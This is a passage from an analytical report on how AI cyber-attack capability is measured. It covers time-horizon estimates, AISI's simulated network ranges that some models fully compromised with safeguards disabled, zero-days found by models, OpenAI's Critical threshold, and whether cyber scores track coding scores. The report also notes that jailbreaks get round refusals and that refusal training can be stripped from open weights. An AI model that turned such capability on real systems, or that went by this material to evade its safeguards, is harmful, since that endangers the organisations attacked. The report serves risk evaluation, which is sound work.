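The measured horizon also depends on who counts as an expert. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) measured a 50% horizon from the results of Cyber Apocalypse, the Hack The Box contest, and found that it changed with the share of top human teams counted as experts. Counting only the fastest teams shortens the human time for each challenge, which shortens the same agent's horizon. Task lengths also depend on how several people's times are combined. METR uses a geometric mean, and an ordinary average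 would make its task lengths about 25% longer.

In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main developers, argues that even errors in task lengths that grow with the length of the task would barely change the long-run doubling time, because the software tasks span a roughly 10,000-fold range of lengths. This defence is weaker for recent changes in the rate of progress. Most of METR's longer tasks have no human timings, and Kwa reports a colleague's warning that a consistent error in their lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

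AISI's data have the same weakness over a much shorter period. Its longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models, have the fewest human timings. If those tasks take experts half as long as AISI assumes, part of the recent jump comes from the time estimates.

### Whether equal multiples mean equal progress

A time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. METR found that this relationship was strong for its software tasks but weak for tests of video understanding. AISI's suite does not fit this pattern neatly, since GPT-5.5 did better on the longest tasks than on the expert tier.

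The relationship between human time and difficulty for models can hold overall but fail over part of the range. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of this relationship for software tasks from data, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grew from 3 to 30 minutes had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

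That finding concerns software, and cyber tasks could have a flat stretch elsewhere or none at all. A flat stretch would make a steady improvement in ability look like a sudden jump in hours, so it is one possible explanation for a model that lands far above the trend. Plotting each task's difficulty for models against its human time would help show whether cyber tasks have a flat stretch, and where. Nguyen and Fithian's correction mostly affects software models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and they don't dispute METR's finding of exponential growth.

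### When the long tasks run out

The largest problem is at the top of the scale, where some models already solve nearly every task. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours. Of the six tasks that take eight hours or more, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token cap, and GPT-5.5 did the same for five.

A model that solved every task in a suite would have no finite horizon, because raising the horizon h would always increase the predicted chance of success and so improve the fit. Real models fail a few tasks, but if they fail short ones about as often as long ones, the curve is almost flat and small changes in the scores can change the horizon greatly. For example, a curve that passes through 90% success at one hour and 88% at eight hours reaches 80% at about 3,800 hours, or nearly two working years. If the eight-hour figure is 86% instead, the 80% horizon is 83 hours.

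AISI's error bars show the same instability. AISI resampled its tasks and attempts 1,000 times to see how much the horizons varied. Each resample has about a 37% chance of leaving out any given task, so in over a third of the resamples GPT-5.5 has a perfect record on the longest tasks. As a result, the upper error bars for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are very large.

METR has the same difficulty with software tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* describes even the expanded suite as nearly saturated, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

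Critics argue that intervals this wide make the measure useless for comparing models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly more capable. Kwa replies that the same tasks tend to be hard for different models, so comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. He agrees that it makes little sense to care whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another, but defends the measure for tracking growth over several orders of magnitude. On that view, AISI's data are good evidence that cyber horizons have been doubling in months rather than years, but they don't reliably show how long Mythos Preview's horizon was.

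AISI's token cap partly solves this problem. Some attempts then fail because they run out of tokens, so the curve bends down again and AISI can calculate a horizon, but that horizon measures only what a model can do on a small token budget.

The newest models Lyptus tested date from February 2026 and the newest AISI tested date from April, so neither study covers GPT-6 Astra. In July 2026, AISI compared models in calendar time and found that the best open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months in earlier internal tests. Measuring this lag doesn't require human completion times, and it remains possible for longer because the trailing model can still score well below the ceiling after the leader has reached it. But the lag doesn't show how fast the leader is improving. Measuring that requires harder and longer tasks, such as AISI's cyber ranges,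 but AISI had only two ranges when it made its time-horizon estimates and excluded them.

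## End-to-end attack simulations

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent gets one target and knows that it contains a flaw. In a cyber range, which simulates a whole network, the agent gets a starting position and a goal, such as taking over a company's systems. The agent has to work out which machines exist, which to attack first, and how to use what it gains from each one to reach the next.

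This takes planning, because most things an agent could try won't advance the attack. The agent must also keep track of small discoveries, such as a password on one machine that it may need on another several hours later. When a step fails, it has to notice, work out why and find another way. Agents have often been weak at this kind of recovery, including on DeepRed's virtual machines.

### Why long attacks fail

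Small failure rates add up over a long attack. If an agent completes each of n steps with probability p, regardless of how the other steps went, it completes all of them with probability pⁿ. On AISI's first range, which has 32 steps, an agent that is 95% reliable at each step would finish about 19% of its attacks (0.95³²), and one that is 99% reliable would finish about 72%.

An agent that can retry a failed step once fails that step only if both tries fail. If the tries are independent, this raises its reliability per step from 95% to 99.75%, and its chance of finishing all 32 steps from 19% to 92%.

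| Success per try | One try per step | Up to two tries | Up to three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 27% | 77% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

An agent that fails 20% of its tries would almost never complete a multi-step attack without retries, but it would complete about 75% of attacks if it had up to three tries per step. The ability to recover from mistakes can therefore matter more than a low error rate.

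The tries are not really independent, however. If an agent lacks the skill for one of the 32 steps, it will fail there however often it tries and however reliable it is on the other 31. Each retry also uses tokens, and on a real network it may alert someone.

### Scaffolds built for attacks

Some published scaffolds do part of the work of a long attack. Incalmo, for example, is a layer between the model and the network that turns the model's high-level decisions about what to do next into commands.

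Such help made a large difference to older models. In the Anthropic experiments described earlier, Claude Sonnet 3.5 needed this kind of toolkit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes do without one. The older model could evidently choose a workable sequence of steps when the toolkit carried them out, so its main weakness on that network was execution. Newer models need less of this help. AISI uses a simple scaffold, and says its results therefore understate what the models can do.

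### The Last Ones

AISI's first range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network, from the first exploration to full control. The network has about 20 machines in four separate sections, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The range doesn't test whether the agent could break in from outside, because the agent starts with access to the network. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the cap AISI uses for its time-horizon estimates.

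In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range.

| Model | Complete runs | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not stated |

The site gentic.news earlier reported that GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 runs in AISI's test, not 3. We can learn almost nothing about the model from a difference of one run.

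Individual runs varied widely around the averages. The first version of Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps in ten attempts. Three complete runs account for 96 of those steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each.

Some steps are probably much harder than others. If all 32 were equally hard and each run ended at its first failure, an agent that averaged 16 steps would succeed at about 95% of the steps it tried and finish about one run in five. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but finished none of its ten runs, which would happen only about 9% of the time under those assumptions. An agent that averaged 22 steps would finish nearly half its runs, but Mythos Preview, which averaged 22, finished three of ten. Ten runs are too few to be sure, but both models finished less often than their averages would suggest, which is what we would expect if agents tended to get stuck at particular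 steps.

Progress also depends on how many tokens an agent spends. According to The Decoder, the progress of older models such as GPT-4o levels off early, while that of the newest models climbs steeply after the first million tokens. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit and expects it would have got further with more. Some older models have only five runs at the full budget, so their results at that budget are less certain.

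The Decoder reported that by July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were completing nearly all of the simulation. The range was close to saturated about three months after a model first completed it.

### Cooling Tower and a second version of the same model

Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, simulates an industrial control system, the kind of network that runs physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, getting stuck in the office-computing part of the network. AISI therefore warned that the failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

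AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its training. This checkpoint completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed The Last Ones twice as often as the earlier checkpoint. AISI took this as evidence that later versions of the same model can noticeably change estimates of what the best AI can do.

The result on The Last Ones is weak evidence for that by itself. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, a gap at least as large as 3 versus 6 out of 10 would still occur more than a third of the time. The completion of Cooling Tower adds some support. Even a real doubling of the success rate could come from a modest improvement in skill. If all the steps in The Last Ones were equally hard, raising the reliability per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough.

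### Zero Energy

Both of these ranges contain weaknesses that their designers put there. To make a harder test, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, which simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the simulation with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The designers listed the ways an attacker might get in, set up defences against them, and deliberately left no route for the agent to find.

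AISI had expected the range to stay difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the result a rapid advance since April.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
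| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs rule out the low success rates that models had on The Last Ones in April, but they don't prove that the model would always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve runs about one time in 20.

News coverage emphasised GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took about three times as long. Some reports also compared the fastest time with the five months of work that went into the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. The comparison doesn't show how fast a human attacker would be. AISI can't precisely quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last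 Ones.

Both Astra models also formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The models are unlikely to have succeeded by recalling a solution, because the range was new and no solution had been published. They also could not look one up, since the range had no internet access.

Several conditions limit what the result means:

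- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or restrict help with hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra was also a version from before the public release.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding to the attack.
- A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI describes their position as one of assumed compromise, as though an attacker already had a foothold.
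- The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. An attacker therefore had less to search but also fewer possible ways in.

The configuration error matters more for the claim that the models can carry out an attack from beginning to end than for comparisons with the earlier ranges, where an agent also starts inside the network. Because AISI planted no route in from outside, it is still unclear whether the range as designed can be broken into. The next version will test starting inside and outside the network separately.

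GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are less informative than the successes because, as AISI notes, the model might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions. But it had nearly completed The Last Ones in July, so Zero Energy reveals differences between models that were barely visible on the older range.

### Irregular's scenarios and real targets

Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on CyScenarioBench, a suite of ten long, multi-stage scenarios in which a model has to plan an attack, adapt and recover from failures. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. If it never solved the tenth, it averaged about 66% on the other nine.

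The same model had a 100% success rate on two of the three kinds of short challenge in Irregular's atomic suite (simulated network attacks, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities). The drop to 59% on the scenarios fits the idea that combining skills is harder than using them one at a time. But the scenarios may also contain individual steps harder than anything in the atomic suite, so the gap doesn't measure only the difficulty of combining skills.

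Irregular groups the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, its suite of real products, by predicted difficulty.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The predictions were not very accurate below the Elite grade. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on all three lower grades, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. When nobody has planted a flaw, evaluators have to guess how difficult one will be to find.

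The zero at the Elite grade is also based on few challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 in total and no more than about 17% in any grade. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, the three lower grades must contain at least 195 challenges, leaving at most 31 for Elite. Even with 31, a model that could solve one Elite challenge in ten would solve none about 4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra still solved no Elite challenges in this test, but a modest improvement could be enough to produce the first success.

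During these tests GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. One let it run commands on a widely used database server, including the latest release at the time. Another let it run code inside a common browser's JavaScript engine. Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox for that challenge, so a complete attack on an ordinary browser would need another flaw. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets".

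### When narrow tasks and ranges give different rankings

A model's score on narrow tasks doesn't reliably predict how far it will get in a range. AISI's July 2026 study of open-weight models gives the clearest example.

| Open-weight model | Comparable model on narrow tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Reached as far as Claude Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

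DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one of the best models of late 2025 on the narrow tasks, but in the range it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which AISI does not count among the leading cyber models of its time. Ranking models by the narrow tasks alone would therefore have placed DeepSeek V4-Pro too high for its ability to attack networks. The results on AISI's other ranges were broadly similar.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, and reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It then stalled, while Opus 4.6 went on to an average of 16 steps. AISI can't tell from these runs whether a model lacked the skill for a particular step or lost track of what it was doing in a long task. AISI also treats the comparison as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has so few ranges.

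Cost complicates the ranking further. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs would help if its failures were partly due to chance, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

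Test results matter most when someone has to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. OpenAI makes that decision under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules first published in December 2023 that ties levels of capability to required safeguards. The highest level for cybersecurity is "Critical". A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them.
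- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

A hardened system is one set up to resist attack, for example by removing unnecessary access and adding layers of protection. The framework's definition sets no threshold for how much hardening is enough or how many systems count as "many", so applying it requires judgement.

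OpenAI had rated its earlier models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High", the level below "Critical". On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that Astra, which was still in development, had reached Critical. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. It released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards.

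OpenAI's reasons mostly concern the condition on zero-days. Besides Astra's ExploitBench scores, OpenAI cited two zero-days that the model discovered and used while working on the version with recent flaws. In expert-led tests, Astra built a chain of exploits that began when a hardened browser opened a file and ended with the model running commands on the computer itself. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

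These results are strong but cover only a few systems. Irregular's findings provide some evidence of breadth, because they include a database, a browser engine and a mobile device, but they also make it less clear that Astra can defeat the best-protected systems. OpenAI and Irregular may not contradict each other, since a browser that OpenAI calls hardened might not count as "fully hardened" to Irregular. Outsiders can't tell whether the two accounts conflict without a shared definition of the term.

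Zero Energy is relevant to the other condition, on complete attacks. AISI says that the results support OpenAI's rating, because the models worked out and executed a new attack on a hardened network when given only a high-level goal. The unintended starting access weakens that support, because the models did most of what the condition describes but didn't have to gain their first foothold. OpenAI's rating doesn't depend on this test, since meeting either condition is enough.

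The threshold describes what a model can do with the right tools and access, not how much damage it is likely to cause. OpenAI concluded both that Astra had critical capabilities and that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to permit release.

### From a simulated attack to a real one

The most common objection to inferring real danger from these tests is that nobody defends the targets. This is true of The Last Ones and Cooling Tower as well as CTF challenges. An agent can retry a failed step until its budget runs out, whereas a real security team might stop the attack after the first mistake.

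Detection could greatly reduce how often an agent completes an attack. Suppose an attack takes 40 actions, and each has a 2% chance of alerting a defender who then ends the attack. An agent that would otherwise always succeed would finish about 45% of the time, or about 13% if the chance of an alert were 5% per action. These alert rates are invented, and the tests so far provide no real ones. AISI therefore says that its Zero Energy results don't show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access to a live network.

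Irregular's atomic suite is the nearest thing to direct evidence. One of its three kinds of challenge is evasion, which presumably means getting past security tools unnoticed. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra was much better at almost everything else. These scores come from one small part of a 22-challenge suite, so they are only weak evidence that the ability to attack undefended systems is growing faster than the ability to stay hidden.

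Many real networks are poorly defended, however, and for them an undefended range is a fairer test. AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's success in April only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. Zero Energy extends that conclusion to a network with stronger protections but no active defenders. Its median run of 15 hours would still give an alert security team most of a day to notice the attack.

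Real attacks are also often simpler than CTF challenges. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. In November, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none involved a new weakness. Many of the attackers used agent frameworks originally designed for authorised security testing, often with cheap open models. According to the NCSC, the agents' tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked.

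If attackers can succeed with old weaknesses and ordinary tools, neither a high nor a low score on expert-level CTFs reliably predicts whether they will. A model that fails every expert challenge could still help a criminal try a known weakness on thousands of organisations. In a speech covered by Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said the risk came less from new methods of attack than from the scale at which AI could find and exploit vulnerabilities that people had tolerated for too long. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

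For ordinary crime, The Last Ones and the cost of running it are probably more informative than Zero Energy. The harder tests matter for organisations whose defences have kept most attackers out. If a model can, on its own, get through a network that experts designed to resist attack, following the standard advice may no longer protect those organisations as well as it did.

Recorded attacks have not yet increased as much as test scores. In late September, software makers were issuing security updates at record rates, but there had been no comparable rise in attacks. Officials were still saying much the same in early November. The NCSC later reported a marked rise in attacks that use AI, but these can become more common without an increase in the total number of attacks. Some victims may also take months to discover a break-in.

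Safeguards are another reason that harm could lag behind capability. AISI tested models without the public version's protections. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses filters and monitoring, and limits the most advanced cyber functions to approved users. However, attackers can keep trying, and some buy access from illegal resellers.

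Safeguards on closed models also protect less once open models catch up, because anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusal training. Open models were only a few months behind in July, but AISI warned that they might not repeat the most recent jumps as quickly. So it is uncertain when an open model will match GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

Defenders can use the same skills to find and repair flaws. Horne said that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, and credited AI with speeding up both discovery and repair. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers still have the advantage for now because they can use AI more freely. The published range results don't show whether he is right, because only the attacker uses AI in those tests. AISI plans for future ranges to include active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

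## Whether cyber scores rise with coding scores

Cyber performance tracks coding ability if models with higher coding scores also tend to have higher cyber scores. Researchers usually measure this with a correlation across models, which is close to 1 if models that do well on one test also do well on the other, and close to 0 if scores on one test don't help predict scores on the other. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between their scores.

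A high correlation between cyber and coding scores is easy to find because newer and larger models are better at nearly everything. A model from 2026 will beat one from 2023 at hacking, programming and chemistry questions, so scores on any two of these will rise together over those years. General ability is therefore a confound, a third factor that can make scores on two skills correlate even if the skills have no particular connection.

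These eight invented models show the problem:

| Model | Year | General ability | Coding score | Cyber score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 26 | 26 |
| B | 2023 | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| C | 2024 | 40 | 46 | 34 |
| D | 2024 | 40 | 34 | 46 |
| E | 2025 | 60 | 66 | 66 |
| F | 2025 | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| G | 2026 | 80 | 86 | 74 |
| H | 2026 | 80 | 74 | 86 |

The correlation between coding and cyber scores is 0.93. But the model with the higher coding score each year had the higher cyber score in 2023 and 2025 and the lower one in 2024 and 2026, so among models of equal general ability, coding scores don't predict cyber scores.

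A partial correlation measures what remains once general ability is held fixed. If r is the correlation between coding and cyber, and a and b are their correlations with general ability, it is

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

In the example, a and b are both 0.966. Their product is 0.933, the same as r, so the partial correlation is zero.

The plain correlation between coding and cyber scores is enough to guess whether next year's stronger models will also be better at hacking. Finding out whether coding has a special connection to hacking requires a partial correlation that controls for general ability, or at least a comparison of models with similar general ability.

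### Published correlations

The research group Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between widely used AI benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Model rankings were therefore almost as consistent across categories as within them.

Epoch AI combines benchmarks into a single measure of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the median correlation between a benchmark and this index was 0.90. If a coding test and a cyber test each correlated at 0.90 with general ability and had no other connection, they would still correlate at 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) with each other. A correlation of 0.8 between coding and cyber scores would therefore be no evidence of a link beyond general ability. The 0.90 is somewhat inflated, though, because the index is built from the same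 benchmarks.

How closely scores on different benchmarks track each other depends as much on the range of models as on the choice of tests. Epoch AI points out that METR's time-horizon results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Scores on a benchmark that covers only one year's models can track other benchmarks much less closely.

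Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other, with no cyber category, but Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) give a coefficient for a cyber test in *Safetywashing*. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge, and used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. The resulting capabilities score accounted for 71% of the variation between models.

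They then compared this score with results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Results on the cybersecurity part had a rank correlation of −0.86 with general capability and −0.857 with the computing power used in training. The correlations are negative because the researchers counted wrong answers as safer, so more capable models tended to know more about cybersecurity.

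This is strong evidence that cyber knowledge rises with general ability, but not that it rises with coding ability in particular. None of the twelve benchmarks was a programming test, and the coefficients were about the same size for biology (−0.875) and chemistry (−0.811), where knowledge doesn't depend on programming skill. The test also consists only of questions, and security knowledge is a poor guide to whether an agent can carry out an attack.

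Coding scores also partly measure a model's general ability. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a principal component analysis found that one general component captured about half of the variation in benchmark scores. The programming benchmarks Aider polyglot and SWE-bench Verified had weights of 0.29 and 0.23 in that component, compared with 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

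### Evidence that the two rise together

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests from Meta, contains an early comparison of coding and hacking skill. The researchers randomly generated small programs, each with a planted flaw, and asked models for an input that would exploit it. Because the programs were new, a model could not have memorised the answers. The researchers tested each model on the same programs several times and averaged the results.

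GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and CodeLlama 70B, which were all good at general programming, did best, but even they did badly. Most models scored zero on the database tasks, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 20%, and most also scored zero on the memory-overflow tasks. Bhatt and colleagues suggested that the ability to exploit flaws might grow with coding ability, and this forecast turned out to be right.

Their result is weaker evidence of a special link between coding and cyber ability. They give no correlation coefficient, and they note that scores also seemed to rise with the number of parameters, so size could explain the whole pattern. CodeLlama 70B, which specialises in code, was among the top scorers. This suggests that training on code helped, but the model was also one of the largest in the test.

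AISI compared how quickly models were improving on cyber and software tasks. It estimated that 80% time horizons doubled every 4.7 months on cyber tasks, and it used METR's results to derive a doubling time of 4.2 months on software tasks since late 2024. Leaving out a single model could change the cyber estimate by as much as the gap between the two figures, so the rates were indistinguishable before April 2026. AISI describes software engineering as related to cyber but broader.

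Similar growth rates could mean that the two skills are connected, or only that both followed general progress. Any two quantities that grow steadily over the same period will correlate almost perfectly. The comparison would be stronger evidence of a link with coding if horizons in an unrelated field had grown at a clearly different rate over the same months.

Comparing models built on the same base removes part of the confound. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 under the title "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities". According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains come from post-training, the stage after the initial training on large amounts of text. A larger base model therefore can't explain why coding and cyber both improved. But post-training can also improve a model's reasoning or its persistence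 on long tasks, so general ability may still account for some of the change.

### Mythos Preview and the Epoch cyber index

If coding and cyber scores always moved together, a model unusually far ahead on one would be about as far ahead on the other. Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented test of this because its cyber scores rose so much.

For Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the researchers combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a cyber version of the ECI. Most of these measure how well a model can build exploits. The method assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

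1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model gets a high C if it does well on benchmarks where other models do badly. This lets the researchers compare models that have not all taken the same tests.

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The Mythos Preview figures are for the version that Anthropic gave to partner companies in April. An earlier version scored close to GPT-5.5. Much of the lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and an Anthropic test on smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain).

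Mythos Preview's lead is mainly in exploiting flaws. Epoch AI is less sure that the model was much better at finding them, because earlier models were already good at this. In the code library curl, which several AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The model's partners reported far more serious flaws after its release, but they had up to $100 million in credits to spend on the search.

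The article doesn't give an equivalent estimate for coding, but a rough one can be calculated from AISI's figures. When AISI added Mythos Preview to METR's software results, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 months to 4. If the original fit used between five and twelve evenly spaced models, that change would put Mythos Preview roughly two months ahead of the software trend. Because the published figures are rounded, the lead could be anywhere from about one month to three. The software tasks may also have been too easy to reveal a larger jump, since METR's suite was close to saturated by then.

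CAISI's July 2026 tests allow a direct comparison with GPT-5.5. They include PortBench, a private test in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another language, and SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems.

| Test | Skill | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Cyber | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive | Cyber | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
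| PortBench | Coding | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Coding | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 83.0 ± 2.7 | 79.0 ± 2.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 92.9 ± 1.8 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |

Mythos Preview had no clear lead over GPT-5.5 in science, so its advantage was not general. The advantage also varied within both cyber and coding. Mythos Preview was far ahead on one cyber test and slightly behind on the other, while on coding it was level on PortBench and ahead on SWE-Bench Verified. Its lead on SWE-Bench Verified was much smaller than its 16.5-point lead on ExploitBench, but scores near the top of a scale have less room to rise. Its odds of success (the share of successes divided by the share of failures) were about twice GPT-5.5's on both benchmarks.

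Mythos Preview's results show that cyber skill can jump well ahead of its trend while the software trend barely changes. They are weaker evidence that the model specialized in hacking and had only ordinary coding skills, since it had the highest coding scores in CAISI's comparison.

The cyber index also can't show whether cyber skill has grown faster than coding skill over several years. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the maths, software engineering and cyber indexes are all scaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. The cyber index can still show a sudden jump by one model.

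### GLM-5.2 and the lag of open models

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 contains a clearer example of a model whose cyber and coding skills differ. CAISI judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2 (December 2025), but its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). On the programming benchmark PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6.

The result depends on the coding test. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 36 points on PortBench but by only 6 on SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, so no developer can have trained on its tasks. The problems in SWE-Bench Verified have been public for years, and both of CAISI's main cyber benchmarks are also public. If Z.ai tuned GLM-5.2 on public tests, or its training data included their solutions, its cyber scores could be inflated relative to its PortBench score.

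GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so CAISI's two comparisons put it about six months behind the leading closed models overall and about four months behind on cyber. Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models point the other way:

| Source | Behind in general | Behind on cyber |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, for GLM-5.2 | about 6 months | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI | 4 months | 6–7 months |
| AISI, for GLM-5.2 | – | 4 months on narrow tasks, nearly 7 on ranges |

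The four-month lag is an average for open models released between January and May 2026, while the six-to-seven-month lag is for GLM-5.3 in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Mythos Preview had raised the cyber frontier in between. Six or seven months before Z.ai's August announcement was January or February, before that jump. When the leader advances suddenly, a follower's lag in months grows until the follower makes the same advance, even if both improve at the same rate in the meantime.

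Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag is also uncertain. The average gap was 8 points on the ECI, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released them more than eight months apart, so the same gap could count as four months or eight, depending on how one converts points to time. Epoch AI also cites some evidence that developers of open models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the general gap look smaller than it is.

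These lags are therefore poor evidence that open models are specifically weak at hacking. AISI's two cyber figures for GLM-5.2 differ by almost three months, about as much as the cyber and general-ability figures differ in the other two rows.

### GPT-6 Astra

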